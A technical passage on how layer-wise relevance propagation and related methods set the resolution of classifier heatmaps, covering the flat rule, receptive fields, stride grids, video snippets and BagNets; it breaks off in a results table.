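A transformer has no built-in knowledge of where a patch lies in the image, so designers add this information in the form of a positional encoding. The earlier LRP methods for transformers passed no relevance to it. In a network that adds the encoding $P_i$ to the patch's own embedding $E_i$ at the input, a map of the patch content alone therefore leaves out part of the score. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, apply the epsilon rule to the addition:

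$$R_{P_i} = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R_{z_i}, \qquad z_i = P_i + E_i$$

The same rule applies to learned encodings and to fixed sine and cosine encodings. Many newer models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys in every attention layer by an angle that depends on position. In these models, the position gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key, computed separately for each layer. The method then adds the positive positional relevance from all layers to the positive relevance of the patch content. Because this drops the negative parts, the finished map shows no evidence against the class and no longer adds up to the score, even though the underlying rules conserve relevance.

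Bakish and colleagues tested this on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. They first removed pixels starting with the least relevant, which should leave the classification intact for longer if the map is good. On this test, their method scored on average 4 points higher than AttnLRP for the predicted class. AttnLRP was better in three of six comparisons when they removed the most relevant pixels first. Overlap with hand-marked outlines of the object improved by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Maps of positional relevance alone covered the object more completely than AttnLRP's, which concentrated on a few patches.

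The new maps may be better at showing the extent of an object without being reliably better at finding the patches that matter most. They are also harder to interpret, since a patch may be bright because of its content or its position, and a single combined map does not separate the two.

### Automating the rules

Every new architecture has so far required new LRP code. The software that accompanies AttnLRP, for example, needs a modified copy of each supported model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead describes DynamicLRP, which attaches propagation rules to elementary operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. It then works without further changes on any network built from operations that have rules.

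DynamicLRP uses the computation graph, the record of operations that a library such as PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients. This record omits values that aren't needed to calculate gradients. For example, the derivative of $a+b$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so the library doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP uses them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder (a "promise") at such a point and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation whose stored values allow it to recompute the missing ones. It then divides the relevance between $a$ and $b$ and passes the result along the path it has already covered, without going through the graph a second time.

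With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models, including VGG-16, ResNet-50, several transformers and models for speech. The remaining 25 nodes came from two operations that, according to the paper, would be trivial to add. In the two-curve removal test, where a larger area is better, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 for VGG-16, compared with 1.69 for the established LRP library Zennit and 1.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. For ViT-B-16 it matched AttnLRP at 1.46. It was faster than the AttnLRP software on the transformer (9.7 images per second against 6.0), slower than Zennit on VGG-16, and needed more memory than either. On a question-answering test for language models, the word fragment with the highest relevance was inside the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

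DynamicLRP automates the bookkeeping, but the user still has to choose the rules and their parameters, and these choices matter. For ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias set $\gamma$ to 130 in the convolution applied to the patches and to 0.001 in the linear layers, and they left out the softmax, as CP-LRP does. For addition, they suggest dividing relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues had used this division as their counterexample. When a skip connection adds 3 and −1, for instance, it gives both terms relevance of the same sign.

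## How region size limits the detail of a map

Propagation rules divide a unit's relevance according to what each input contributed. Bag-of-words classifiers offer no such information for the last step, from a local feature to the pixels of its window, so Bach and colleagues give every pixel in the window an equal share. If $R_l$ is the relevance of local feature $l$ and $\mathrm{area}(l)$ is the set of pixels in its window, the relevance of pixel $q$ is

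$$R_q = \sum_{l:\,q\in\mathrm{area}(l)} \frac{R_l}{|\mathrm{area}(l)|}$$

The sum runs over all local features whose windows contain the pixel. The formula conserves relevance because it divides each local feature's relevance equally among the $|\mathrm{area}(l)|$ pixels in its window. The larger SIFT windows in one experiment were 36 pixels wide, so each pixel in such a window received 1/1,296 of the local feature's relevance.

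The original method computes one relevance for each local feature, because the classifier compares the whole descriptor with the visual words. In the 2015 experiments, the strength of a match depended on a visual word's rank among the words closest to the descriptor, and a rank does not split into contributions from the descriptor's separate numbers. Even if each number had its own relevance, it would be unclear how to assign that relevance to pixels. Some of the descriptors recorded quantiles of colour intensity, such as the value that 30% of the pixels fall below. Every pixel in the window helps to determine this value, but hardly any pixel has it. Dividing the relevance equally among the window's pixels avoids guessing which ones mattered, but it blurs the map.

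### One decisive pixel

A one-dimensional image shows exactly how much detail is lost. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Bach and colleagues.) Take a row of pixels with a window of width $w$ at every position, and suppose that a single pixel is responsible for the entire score of 1. All $w$ windows that cover this pixel see it equally well, so each gets a relevance of $1/w$. Each window then spreads its relevance over its own $w$ pixels, which makes $1/w^2$ per pixel. A pixel at distance $d$ from the decisive one lies in $w-|d|$ of these windows, so its relevance is

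$$R(d) = \frac{w-|d|}{w^2} \quad\text{for } |d|<w$$

and zero further away. The map is a triangle that peaks at the decisive pixel and falls in a straight line to zero on both sides.

| Window width $w$ | Relevance of the decisive pixel | Pixels with some relevance, $2w-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 17 |
| 36 | 1/36 | 71 |

For $w=3$ the five relevances are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which add up to 1. In two dimensions, each pixel's relevance is the product of its horizontal and vertical values. With 36-pixel windows, the decisive pixel receives less than a thousandth of the relevance, and the rest is spread over a block of 71 by 71 pixels.

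The peak is still in the right place, so a viewer could locate an isolated decisive pixel in a noise-free map. Detail is lost when there are two such pixels. If they contribute equally and their triangles add up, the map between them is flat when they are no more than $w$ pixels apart, and they look like one bar. A dip appears between two peaks only when the distance exceeds $w$. The granularity of the map, the smallest detail it can show, is therefore the width of the window.

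Suppose the windows are replaced by the units of a convolutional layer whose kernels have the same width $w$. The units are ReLUs without biases, and only the decisive pixel has a non-zero value. Every active unit that covers this pixel then has exactly one non-zero contribution, so the basic rule assigns all of the unit's relevance to that pixel. The map is a single pixel with a relevance of 1, whether $w$ is 3 or 9. In a real photograph, the neighbouring pixels aren't zero and also receive some relevance, but their shares depend on their values and weights, so a kernel with nearly all its weight on one position still gives a sharp map.

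A unit's receptive field limits where its relevance can land but does not determine where in the field it lands. Relevance travels only along the network's connections, so a pixel without a path to the unit cannot receive any of its relevance under any propagation rule. This limit applies to each unit separately. The class score depends on the whole image, so its receptive field excludes no pixel from the finished map. A map can be sharp even when the receptive field is large. It becomes coarse when the regions are large and the last propagation steps do not take into account what happened inside them, which is why pixels just outside a shape took on its colour in Bach and colleagues' experiment with polygons and circles.

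### Overlapping tiles

In that experiment the classifier received the picture in tiles of 102 by 102 pixels, placed 34 pixels apart. Each pixel far enough from the border therefore lay in nine tiles, and Bach and colleagues averaged the nine maps.

Averaging adds no further blur if the local features sit at the same places in every tile, because their windows then coincide and the granularity remains 36 pixels. However, the relevance of visual words that matched nothing does become coarser. It is divided equally among all of a tile's local features, so it has no more detail than the tile itself, and averaging turns it into a background that changes in steps of 34 pixels. The finished map shows the fine and coarse parts in the same colours, so a viewer can't tell them apart.

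The tiles also have to be on a common scale. Dividing each tile's map by its own largest value makes a tile with no real evidence look as vivid as one with a lot of evidence. Bach and colleagues recommend dividing by a maximum taken over many images when the aim is to show how the classifier decides, since this preserves the relative strength of evidence across tiles.

### Choosing a cut-off layer

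Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, made the loss of detail adjustable by defining a cut-off point in the backward pass. Above it, relevance follows the activations and learned weights as usual, and below it only the receptive fields matter. Bag-of-words maps had always needed such a cut-off just above the pixels. Neural networks had none, but users can add one.

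For a convolutional network, producing a coarser map requires a change only near the input. The backward pass runs normally to the pooling layer above the first convolution, and each unit's relevance is then divided equally among all the pixels that feed it. Applying the normal rule and then averaging the messages within each kernel position gives the same result. Blurring the finished heatmap gives a slightly different one, because this method averages within each unit before messages from different units are added at each pixel. The averaging also cancels messages of opposite sign within a unit, which makes coarse maps less noisy as well as less detailed. For example, a unit with relevance 1 that would have sent out 1,000 and −999 now spreads only the 1 across its pixels.

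For bag-of-words classifiers the aim was the reverse, to move the cut-off closer to the pixels. The classifier in the 2016 paper uses Fisher vectors, which replace the visual words with $K$ bell-shaped clusters. For each cluster $k$ and each entry $i$ of a local feature $l$, the classifier records how far the entry lies from the cluster's mean, $\Psi_{\mu_k}(l)_i$, and how its squared distance compares with the cluster's variance, $\Psi_{\sigma_k}(l)_i$. The clusters have no correlations between entries, so entry $i$ of the local feature affects only the numbers recorded for entry $i$. Relevance can therefore return to the separate entries:

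$$R_{l,i} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\Psi_{\mu_k}(l)_i}{\sum_{l'}\Psi_{\mu_k}(l')_i}\,R_{\mu_k,i} + \frac{\Psi_{\sigma_k}(l)_i}{\sum_{l'}\Psi_{\sigma_k}(l')_i}\,R_{\sigma_k,i}\right)$$

Here $R_{\mu_k,i}$ and $R_{\sigma_k,i}$ are the relevances of the two recorded numbers after pooling. Before this step, the classifier compressed each SIFT descriptor from 128 entries to 80. The compression is linear, so the basic rule can pass relevance back through it to the original entries. Both steps need a stabiliser in the denominator, as in the epsilon rule, because the entries can be negative and nearly cancel.

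The descriptor's entries must still be connected with pixels, which SIFT makes possible. A SIFT descriptor divides its window into 4 by 4 bins and counts edges in eight directions in each bin, which gives the 128 entries. Adding up the eight relevances of a bin and spreading the sum over that bin, instead of the whole window, makes the relevance of each local feature 16 times as fine. In the one-dimensional example, a 36-pixel window has four bins of 9 pixels. The decisive pixel's relevance rises from 1/36 to 1/9 and the triangle shrinks from 71 pixels to 17, as if the window were 9 pixels wide. Pixels within a bin still receive equal shares. Quantile descriptors have no comparable grid of bins, so this refinement doesn't apply to them directly.

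Bach and colleagues compared the Fisher vector classifier with a convolutional network on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. The network was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%. The two classifiers' coarse maps looked alike, with relevance on the lower half of cars and the faces of dogs, but their fine maps differed. In a picture of a dog in snow, the Fisher vector classifier responded to black pebbles that resembled eyes, while the network responded to an arrangement that resembled a dog's face, with a nose below the eyes. In living rooms, the network also treated a chandelier as evidence for the class "chair". Only the fine map made it clear that the Fisher vector classifier recognised chairs mostly by the structure of the chair itself.

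Bach and colleagues conclude from such cases that a coarse map shows where the classifier focuses and a fine map shows which visual cues it uses. Part of this is true by construction, since a map cannot display a cue smaller than its granularity. The evidence for the rest is visual inspection of a few pictures. They did not measure whether people draw more accurate conclusions from either kind of map, and they also chose the stabiliser for the Fisher vectors by eye. The network's maps were sparser even without a cut-off, because the Fisher vector maps cannot show detail smaller than a SIFT bin. A difference in sparseness is therefore not evidence that one classifier uses more of the picture than the other.

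### The flat rule

Later work expresses the cut-off as one more propagation rule. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, call it the flat rule and write it with the musical sign ♭. A unit with $N_j$ inputs sends each of them

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{R_j}{N_j}$$

The flat rule does not use pixel values, so a black pixel can receive relevance like any other, and changing which value counts as zero does not change the map. Users typically apply the rule to only the first convolution or the first few, and use other rules in the layers above. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which compares LRP rules for use in geoscience, describes the number of flat layers as the user's way to control the heatmap's resolution.

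The flat rule makes sense only where each unit sees a limited region. In a fully connected layer every unit sees every input. Two such units with relevances of 3 and 2 and three shared inputs would give each input $1 + 2/3 = 5/3$, whatever the image contained. For these layers Bach and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a rule based on squared weights might do better:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{kj}^2}\,R_j$$

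If the two units have weights of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), the inputs get 1.5, 2.5 and 1. This rule also ignores the input values, but it does use the learned weights.

Several flat layers in a row give more relevance to the middle of the receptive field than to its edges, because the middle pixels have more routes to the unit. Along one row of the 12-pixel field in the small network from the first section, an edge pixel gets 1/162 of the unit's relevance and each of the two central pixels gets 26/162. These shares follow the bell curve of the effective receptive field for equally weighted kernels. Relevance is therefore spread evenly over the window of a local feature or a single convolution, but only roughly evenly when the cut-off is higher up.

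Adding up the variances of VGG-16's thirteen convolutions and five pooling layers gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 28 pixels. The full receptive field is 212 pixels wide, and an even spread over it would have a standard deviation of about 61 pixels. Calculating granularity from the receptive field's size would therefore make such a map seem more than twice as coarse as it is.

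Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a cat and a dog classified by VGG-16. When they apply the flat rule only to the first convolution, whose receptive field is 3 pixels wide, the map shows local features. Applying it to the first three convolutions, whose combined receptive field is 10 pixels wide, makes the map visibly coarser. When they apply it to the entire convolutional stack, the map shows only roughly where each animal is. The relevance still separates cat from dog, because the distinction between the classes arises in the layers above the stack.

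They also measured whether using the flat rule in the first layer improves localisation. For each photograph, they took the share of positive relevance inside the box around the object and divided it by the box's share of the image area. A map that colours all pixels equally scores 1. They had first checked that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering its surroundings. In all four cases below, the other convolutions used the alpha-beta rule and the fully connected layers used the basic or epsilon rule.

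| Network and photographs | Alpha-beta setting | Without flat rule | With flat rule in first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 2.475 | 2.716 |
| CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 2.664 | 2.598 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 1.797 | 1.902 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 1.704 | 1.704 |

The flat rule helped with $\alpha=2$ but not with $\alpha=1$. This is probably because $\alpha=2$ produces positive and negative messages that partly cancel, and the score counts only positive relevance. Dividing relevance equally in the last propagation step removes some stray positive pixels. The improvement would then come from less noise rather than the coarser grain. The boxes are also much larger than a first-layer kernel, which is 3 or 11 pixels wide, so the score does not measure whether the fine detail in a map is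 correct.

A better reason to use the rule is to compare networks. In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) studied four networks that estimate age or gender from a photograph of a face. The networks' lower layers had kernels of very different sizes, from 2 or 3 pixels in VGG-16 to 11 in CaffeNet. Under the ordinary rules, this difference alone would have given some networks' maps a finer texture than others'. The researchers therefore applied the flat rule to some of the lower layers in each network to give the maps a similar level of detail. About three convolutions in VGG-16, with a receptive field of 10 pixels, correspond to one in CaffeNet. The match can only be approximate, because VGG-16 then spreads relevance in a bell curve, while CaffeNet spreads it evenly over a square.

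### Measuring a receptive field with relevance

The flat rule can also be used to calculate receptive fields. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) do this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, as part of a method that produces separate heatmaps for selected feature maps, such as one that responds to fur. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance from all feature maps, so a bright pixel does not show which pattern the network found there. Concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of the selected feature maps in a layer and sets the rest to zero before continuing the backward pass.

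LRP can find a unit's receptive field by starting with a relevance of 1 for that unit and 0 for every other unit in its layer, then applying the flat rule in every layer down to the input. The receptive field is the set of pixels with non-zero relevance. The result agrees with the recurrence for kernel sizes and strides, but the user needs only software that runs LRP, not a formula for the architecture. The method also works for units near the border, where part of the field lies in the padding and the visible part is a rectangle instead of a square. Pixels with more routes to the unit get higher values, but these values don't measure the effective receptive field of the trained network because the flat rule ignores the learned weights.

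Achtibat and colleagues use the receptive field to work out what a feature map detects. They collect the photographs in which the map is most active or most relevant, and crop each one to the receptive field of the map's strongest unit. This removes distractions, but the crop is only an upper limit on the size of the pattern. In the upper layers, a receptive field can cover most of the picture, and the pattern may be a small part of it. They therefore run LRP again, starting from the feature map's activation, to find the decisive pixels within the crop.

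In one case the full-size photographs, one of which showed a field of flowers, had no obvious common element. The crops and heatmaps pointed to red and orange areas, which in the flower picture were some pots near the bottom left corner. In another case the most striking features were a red spot on a bird's head and a blue spark on a drill, but the relevance was on the stripes of the bird's breast and on thin, hair-like sparks. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the more striking features had misled them too. These are individual examples, but they illustrate the general result that the receptive field narrowed the search to a region, and finding the feature within it required the learned weights.

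### Stopping at a hidden layer

One can stop the backward pass at a hidden layer instead of spreading relevance with the flat rule. The relevance is then added up at each position of the layer's grid, and the grid is enlarged to the size of the image. The result has the same form as a Grad-CAM map.

The squares of such a map can look more precise than they are. On a 224-pixel image, a 7 by 7 grid has squares 32 pixels wide. But a final unit of ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, so evidence far outside a square can determine its colour. Enlarging the grid relies on the assumption that a unit responds to what is in the middle of its field. This is often reasonable, since convolutions are local and the middle has the most influence, but the architecture does not guarantee it. Interpolating between the squares blurs the map without adding information.

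*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compared maps from different depths of a network. It used gradients and two related methods rather than LRP. One of the two was DeepLift, which passes contributions back through the layers relative to a reference image. Maps at the input were noisy, maps at the last convolution lacked detail, and maps at hidden layers fell in between. In a network that detects tumours in microscope images, earlier layers highlighted the outlines of cell nuclei, and deeper layers highlighted whole nuclei. Changing the depth therefore changed what the map showed as well as its sharpness. This fits Bach and colleagues' distinction between coarse and fine maps, though again only as judged by inspection.

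Two numerical tests support the use of hidden layers. The deletion test greys out pixels in order of importance and records the classifier's output, so lower scores are better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher scores are better. Across four networks and two tests, the best map came from a hidden layer in six of the eight cases and from the input in the other two. For ResNet-50, DeepLift's insertion score at its best layer was 0.706, compared with 0.684 for Grad-CAM, and its deletion score was 0.044, compared with 0.147.

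The best layer differed between the two tests. In ResNet-50, it was in the first of the network's four stages for deletion and in the third for insertion. In ResNet-34, the best layers for DeepLift were in the first and second stages. A plausible explanation is that removing a few precisely chosen pixels is enough to destroy a classification, but restoring one takes a coherent region. If so, the right level of detail, and therefore the best cut-off layer, depends on what the map is for.

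### Grid patterns from stride

Some of the finest detail in a heatmap is unrelated to the image. A kernel that moves two or more pixels at a time processes some pixels differently from others, and the backward pass reproduces these differences as a regular grid.

Herdt and colleagues give a minimal example in which a 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves in steps of two across a 16×16 image whose pixels all have the value 1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth, which produces a checkerboard pattern even though the image is uniform. If the kernel moved one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient would be 2.

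The basic rule of LRP gives the same pattern. The contributions to each unit sum to 2, so a relevance of 1 splits into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, the first three pixels each receive a third and the fourth receives nothing.

Even the flat rule, which uses no weights, can leave a grid pattern in the heatmap. If a kernel of width 3 moves in steps of two, neighboring windows overlap by one pixel, so along a row every other pixel belongs to two windows and the rest to one. If each unit has a relevance of 1, the pixels alternate between 2/3 and 1/3. In two dimensions, the brightest pixels get four times as much relevance as the faintest. The pattern disappears only if the kernel width is a multiple of the stride, as in 2×2 pooling with a stride of 2. Bag-of-words maps have the same problem when the windows are several pixels apart. With 9-pixel windows placed every 3 pixels,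 the triangle from the earlier example becomes a staircase with steps 3 pixels wide, and the decisive pixel could be any of the three on the top step.

*Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) attributes the grid in its heatmaps to strides greater than 1. The heatmaps are made with Deconvnet, another method that works backwards through the layers, and the paper's remedy is to run the backward pass with a stride of 1 and resize that pass's input to fit. Herdt and colleagues tried three other remedies. One averages four copies of the gradient, each shifted by at most one pixel in each direction, and another does the corresponding averaging in the forward pass. The third replaces each strided convolution after the first with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth reduction in size between them, and trains this replacement to imitate the original layer.

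The imitation closely matched the original network. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the maps had less noise. Averaging in the forward pass did much more damage, reducing ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.29% to 53.25%. But the smoother maps were not clearly more faithful. Averaged over the ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, DeepLift's insertion score was 2.14% higher on the imitation than on the original, but its deletion score was 11.8% higher, which is worse. Averaging the gradients raised the insertion score by 0.84% and the deletion score by 16.2%.

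Herdt and colleagues suspect that the stride makes the original networks depend more on some pixels than on others. If so, part of the checkerboard would correctly describe the classifier, even though it is useless for describing the object. Removing it makes the map easier to read but less accurate on the deletion test. None of these experiments used LRP, but the unequal coverage comes from the network itself and affects every method that works backwards through it.

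### The patch grid of vision transformers

The gradual growth of the receptive field in a convolutional network has no counterpart in a standard vision transformer. The softmax gives every patch an attention weight above zero, so after the first attention layer each token already contains something from every patch. The receptive field of a token is the whole image from then on. (Some variants allow attention only between neighbouring patches, and in these the field grows with depth again.)

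The receptive field therefore does not limit where a token's relevance can go. The share that goes to distant patches depends on the attention weights for each image. Skip connections also carry each token's earlier content past the attention layer, so relevance can pass directly back to the token's own patch. The flat rule does not help in these layers, because it would divide a token's relevance equally among all the tokens, of which a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 196, and produce a nearly uniform map, as in a fully connected layer.

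The map nevertheless shows a grid, which comes from the step before the first attention layer. The network turns each patch into a token by multiplying its pixels by learned weights. This is a convolution whose kernel width and stride are both 16, so the patches do not overlap and each pixel contributes to only one token. If the backward pass stops at the tokens, or spreads each token's relevance evenly over its patch, the map is a 14 by 14 grid of squares.

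In the one-dimensional example, the decisive pixel then produces a block of 16 equal values of 1/16. The block stays the same wherever in the patch the pixel lies, but if the pixel crosses into the next patch, the whole block shifts by 16 pixels. Overlapping windows of the same width would instead give a triangle that peaks at the decisive pixel, also with a value of 1/16.

Passing relevance through the learned weights of the patch layer produces detail within each square, but this detail is not fully reliable. The same weights apply in every patch, so their texture can repeat across the map every 16 pixels. Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border are multiplied by entirely different weights and belong to different tokens, so the relevance can change abruptly even where the image does not. The choice of rule for this layer can soften the texture. For example, Lee and Millan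 Arias chose a very large $\gamma$, which suppresses nearly all negative contributions.

Smaller patches make the squares smaller. With 8-pixel patches, the same image has 784 tokens, and the attention matrix has 16 times as many entries. The patch size, unlike the cut-off layer, is part of the network, so changing it means training a different classifier, which may rely on different evidence.

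## Experiments that change the window or the receptive field

A classifier's heatmaps usually change when it works with larger patches, windows or receptive fields. The map may be blurred, with the same evidence spread over more pixels. Or the classifier may be using different evidence, because one that processes more of the image at once can learn to recognise things that don't fit into a smaller region. With small windows it might recognise a bicycle by its spokes, and with large ones by how the wheels and frame fit together. These two cases can be hard to distinguish, since a blurred map of the spokes can look much like an accurate map of the whole bicycle.

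The effect of blur can be studied alone by redrawing a trained classifier's map at several levels of detail without changing the classifier. Bach and colleagues did this with their cut-off layer. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) did something similar for a program that diagnoses machine faults from signals, using a scoring method unrelated to LRP. With the classifier unchanged, the map became coarser as the blocks that received a joint score grew, and at the largest block size it no longer separated the contributions of two components of the signal.

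A change in the evidence a classifier uses is harder to isolate, but comparing accuracy helps. Accuracy does not depend on how the heatmaps are drawn, so if a larger region makes a classifier clearly more accurate, the classifier must be using information that it did not use before. Equal accuracy does not show that the evidence is the same, because two classifiers can be right equally often while using different information.

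### Polygons and circles

With artificial images, researchers can know in advance where the evidence is. In 2015, Bach and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on tiles of 102 by 102 pixels that contained polygons, circles, both or neither. A tile counted as positive if it had at least one polygon, with or without circles. The shapes could be anywhere in the tile, and neither the labels nor the local features recorded their positions.

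The local features were SIFT descriptors of two sizes, the larger with windows 36 pixels wide. The classifier used 128 visual words for each size. Each descriptor counted towards its four closest visual words, with the weight halving from each word to the next closest. Bach and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to get from the score to the visual words, and LRP for the steps after that. The heatmap of a test image is the average over its overlapping tiles.

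In the heatmap, polygons had positive values, circles had weakly negative values, and areas far from any shape had values close to zero. The weak values for circles make sense because circles could also appear in tiles that contained a polygon. The heatmap located shapes much smaller than the tile, although the classifier was trained only to detect whether a tile contained a polygon.

The map also coloured empty pixels beside the shapes, because the even-spreading formula gives every pixel in a window the same relevance. A 36-pixel window that just touches a polygon extends about 35 pixels beyond it, or up to about 50 if the window lies diagonally, as some could because they were rotated to follow the main edge direction. The background was known to be blank, so this colouring must be blur, except perhaps right next to an edge.

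The test fed descriptors of both sizes to the same classifier, so it did not compare window sizes, and the published result is a single picture. The picture supports the explanation that windows cause the halo, but repeating the test with narrower windows would have been a proper test of it.

### Relevance at the edges of video snippets

A second experiment with LRP concerns windows in time. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, studied a convolutional network that recognises 487 sports from snippets of 16 video frames. They explained its predictions for 1,000 test videos, using the rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ in the hidden layers and the first-layer rule at the pixels. For each frame $t$ they added up the relevance $R_t$ of its pixels and divided by the total:

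$$P_t = \frac{R_t}{\sum_{t'} R_{t'}}$$

The frames at both ends of the 16-frame snippet had the largest shares of relevance, which Anders and colleagues call the border effect. They measured it by fitting a curve $Bt^2 + Ct + D$ to the average shares, where a positive $B$ means more relevance at the ends. On the fitted curve, the first and last frames each have a share of roughly 9% or 10% and the middle frames about 4%, compared with 6.25% (1/16) if all frames mattered equally. They also fitted a straight line $Lt + A$ and found a smaller tendency for later frames to receive more relevance, the lookahead effect.

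The two controls were the same network before training and the trained network's sensitivity analysis, which uses squared gradients.

| | LRP, trained | Sensitivity, trained | LRP, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border effect $B$ | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | −0.0005 |
| Lookahead effect $L$ | 0.0007 | −0.0012 | −0.0002 |

In the untrained network, the middle frames had the most relevance, as expected, because they have more paths to the output. Training reversed this pattern, so the border effect cannot be a by-product of the architecture. The border effect also appeared with both methods. The evidence for the lookahead effect is weaker, because sensitivity analysis gave it the opposite sign.

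Anders and colleagues suspected that the network relied on the ends of the snippet to compensate for the missing frames before and after it. To test this, they changed the step between the chosen frames without retraining the network. The snippet always had 16 frames. With a step of 1/16, these were all copies of the same frame, and with a step of 32, they spanned 481 frames of video. The border effect was strong at small steps and weakened as the step increased.

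When all 16 frames are identical, the end frames contain nothing that the middle ones lack, so a strong border effect must come from the learned weights. The network could be compensating for missing context, but it could also have learned to compare the beginning of a movement with its end, because those frames usually differ most.

The lookahead effect arose because many videos open with a title screen, which contains little evidence about the sport. When Anders and colleagues moved the snippet through the video in steps of 8 frames, the effect was high only for snippets starting at frames 0, 8 and 16, and low and constant after that.

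The step size also affected accuracy. The network had been trained with a step of 1, and the correct sport was among its top five guesses for about 60% of videos. A step of 2 raised this by about one percentage point without extra computation, and larger steps lowered it again. The gain is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.5 points that a 60% accuracy would have on 1,000 videos, the number used for the heatmaps. The comparison is somewhat more precise if both step sizes were tested on the same videos. The border effect kept shrinking at steps larger than 2 even though accuracy fell, so a weaker border effect does not by itself indicate better predictions.

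Blur does not affect these results, because every map had one value per pixel and frame, regardless of the step. The experiment shows that a trained network can distribute relevance within its window according to what the window leaves out. A network can also learn the opposite pattern, with relevance concentrated in the middle, as in a pathology study that labelled each training patch by its centre. Changing the step cannot show what a network trained on longer snippets would learn.

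### BagNets

Building the same classifier with several receptive fields is a direct way to study region size. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this with BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose last convolutional units have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. They replaced most of the 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which do not widen the field, and changed some of the strides. One 3×3 kernel remains at the start and one in each of the first two, three or four stages of the network. The kernel at the start gives a field of 3 pixels. Because the units lie further apart in each later stage, the kernels in the four stages add 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, so keeping the first two, three or four of them gives a field of 9, 17 or 33 pixels.

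BagNets need no propagation rule to produce a map. For each window $n$, the network computes a vector $h_n$ of 2,048 numbers. It averages these vectors over all $N$ windows and multiplies the average by the class weights $w_c$. Averaging and multiplying by fixed weights can change places:

$$S_c = w_c\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_c\cdot h_n$$

The class score is exactly the average of the windows' scores, provided any class bias is added to each window's score as a constant. Each window's score depends only on the pixels inside that window. An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a set of class weights, so the same equation holds for it. But its final units have receptive fields wider than the image, so a term of the sum does not correspond to a small region.

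The map gives exact scores for windows but not for pixels. Within each 33 × 33-pixel window, the classifier is still a deep non-linear network, and the equation does not divide the window's score among its 1,089 pixels. The older bag-of-words maps had the same granularity problem, but this map avoids their arbitrary choices above the window level.

With 17-pixel windows, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about the accuracy of AlexNet. With 33-pixel windows, this rose to 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge report the accuracy for 9-pixel windows only in a graph. Blur cannot make a classifier more accurate, so the gain from 17 to 33 pixels shows that the classifier used different evidence.

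The highest-scoring windows show that BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the photograph. They classified one picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the edges of green cucumber slices. An accurate map of what the classifier used in either picture would highlight something other than the object.

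### Do ordinary networks use small regions too?

If ordinary networks relied on the same small features as BagNets, enlarging the receptive field would mainly blur their maps. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on the score add up exactly to the joint effect if the covered parts are further apart than one window. For a BagNet, a picture of five loose wheels therefore contains more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of an actual bicycle. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so they seem to use some larger-scale evidence.

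In another test, they used heatmaps to choose which parts of a picture to hide from an ordinary network. They divided the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, masked the 100 blocks with the highest values (about 13% of the area of a 224-pixel picture), and recorded the average probability that the network still gave to its leading class. A lower average means the map found parts that mattered more. The first three maps in the table come from the tested network, while the BagNet maps come from a different network and use no information about the tested one.

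| Map used for masking | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
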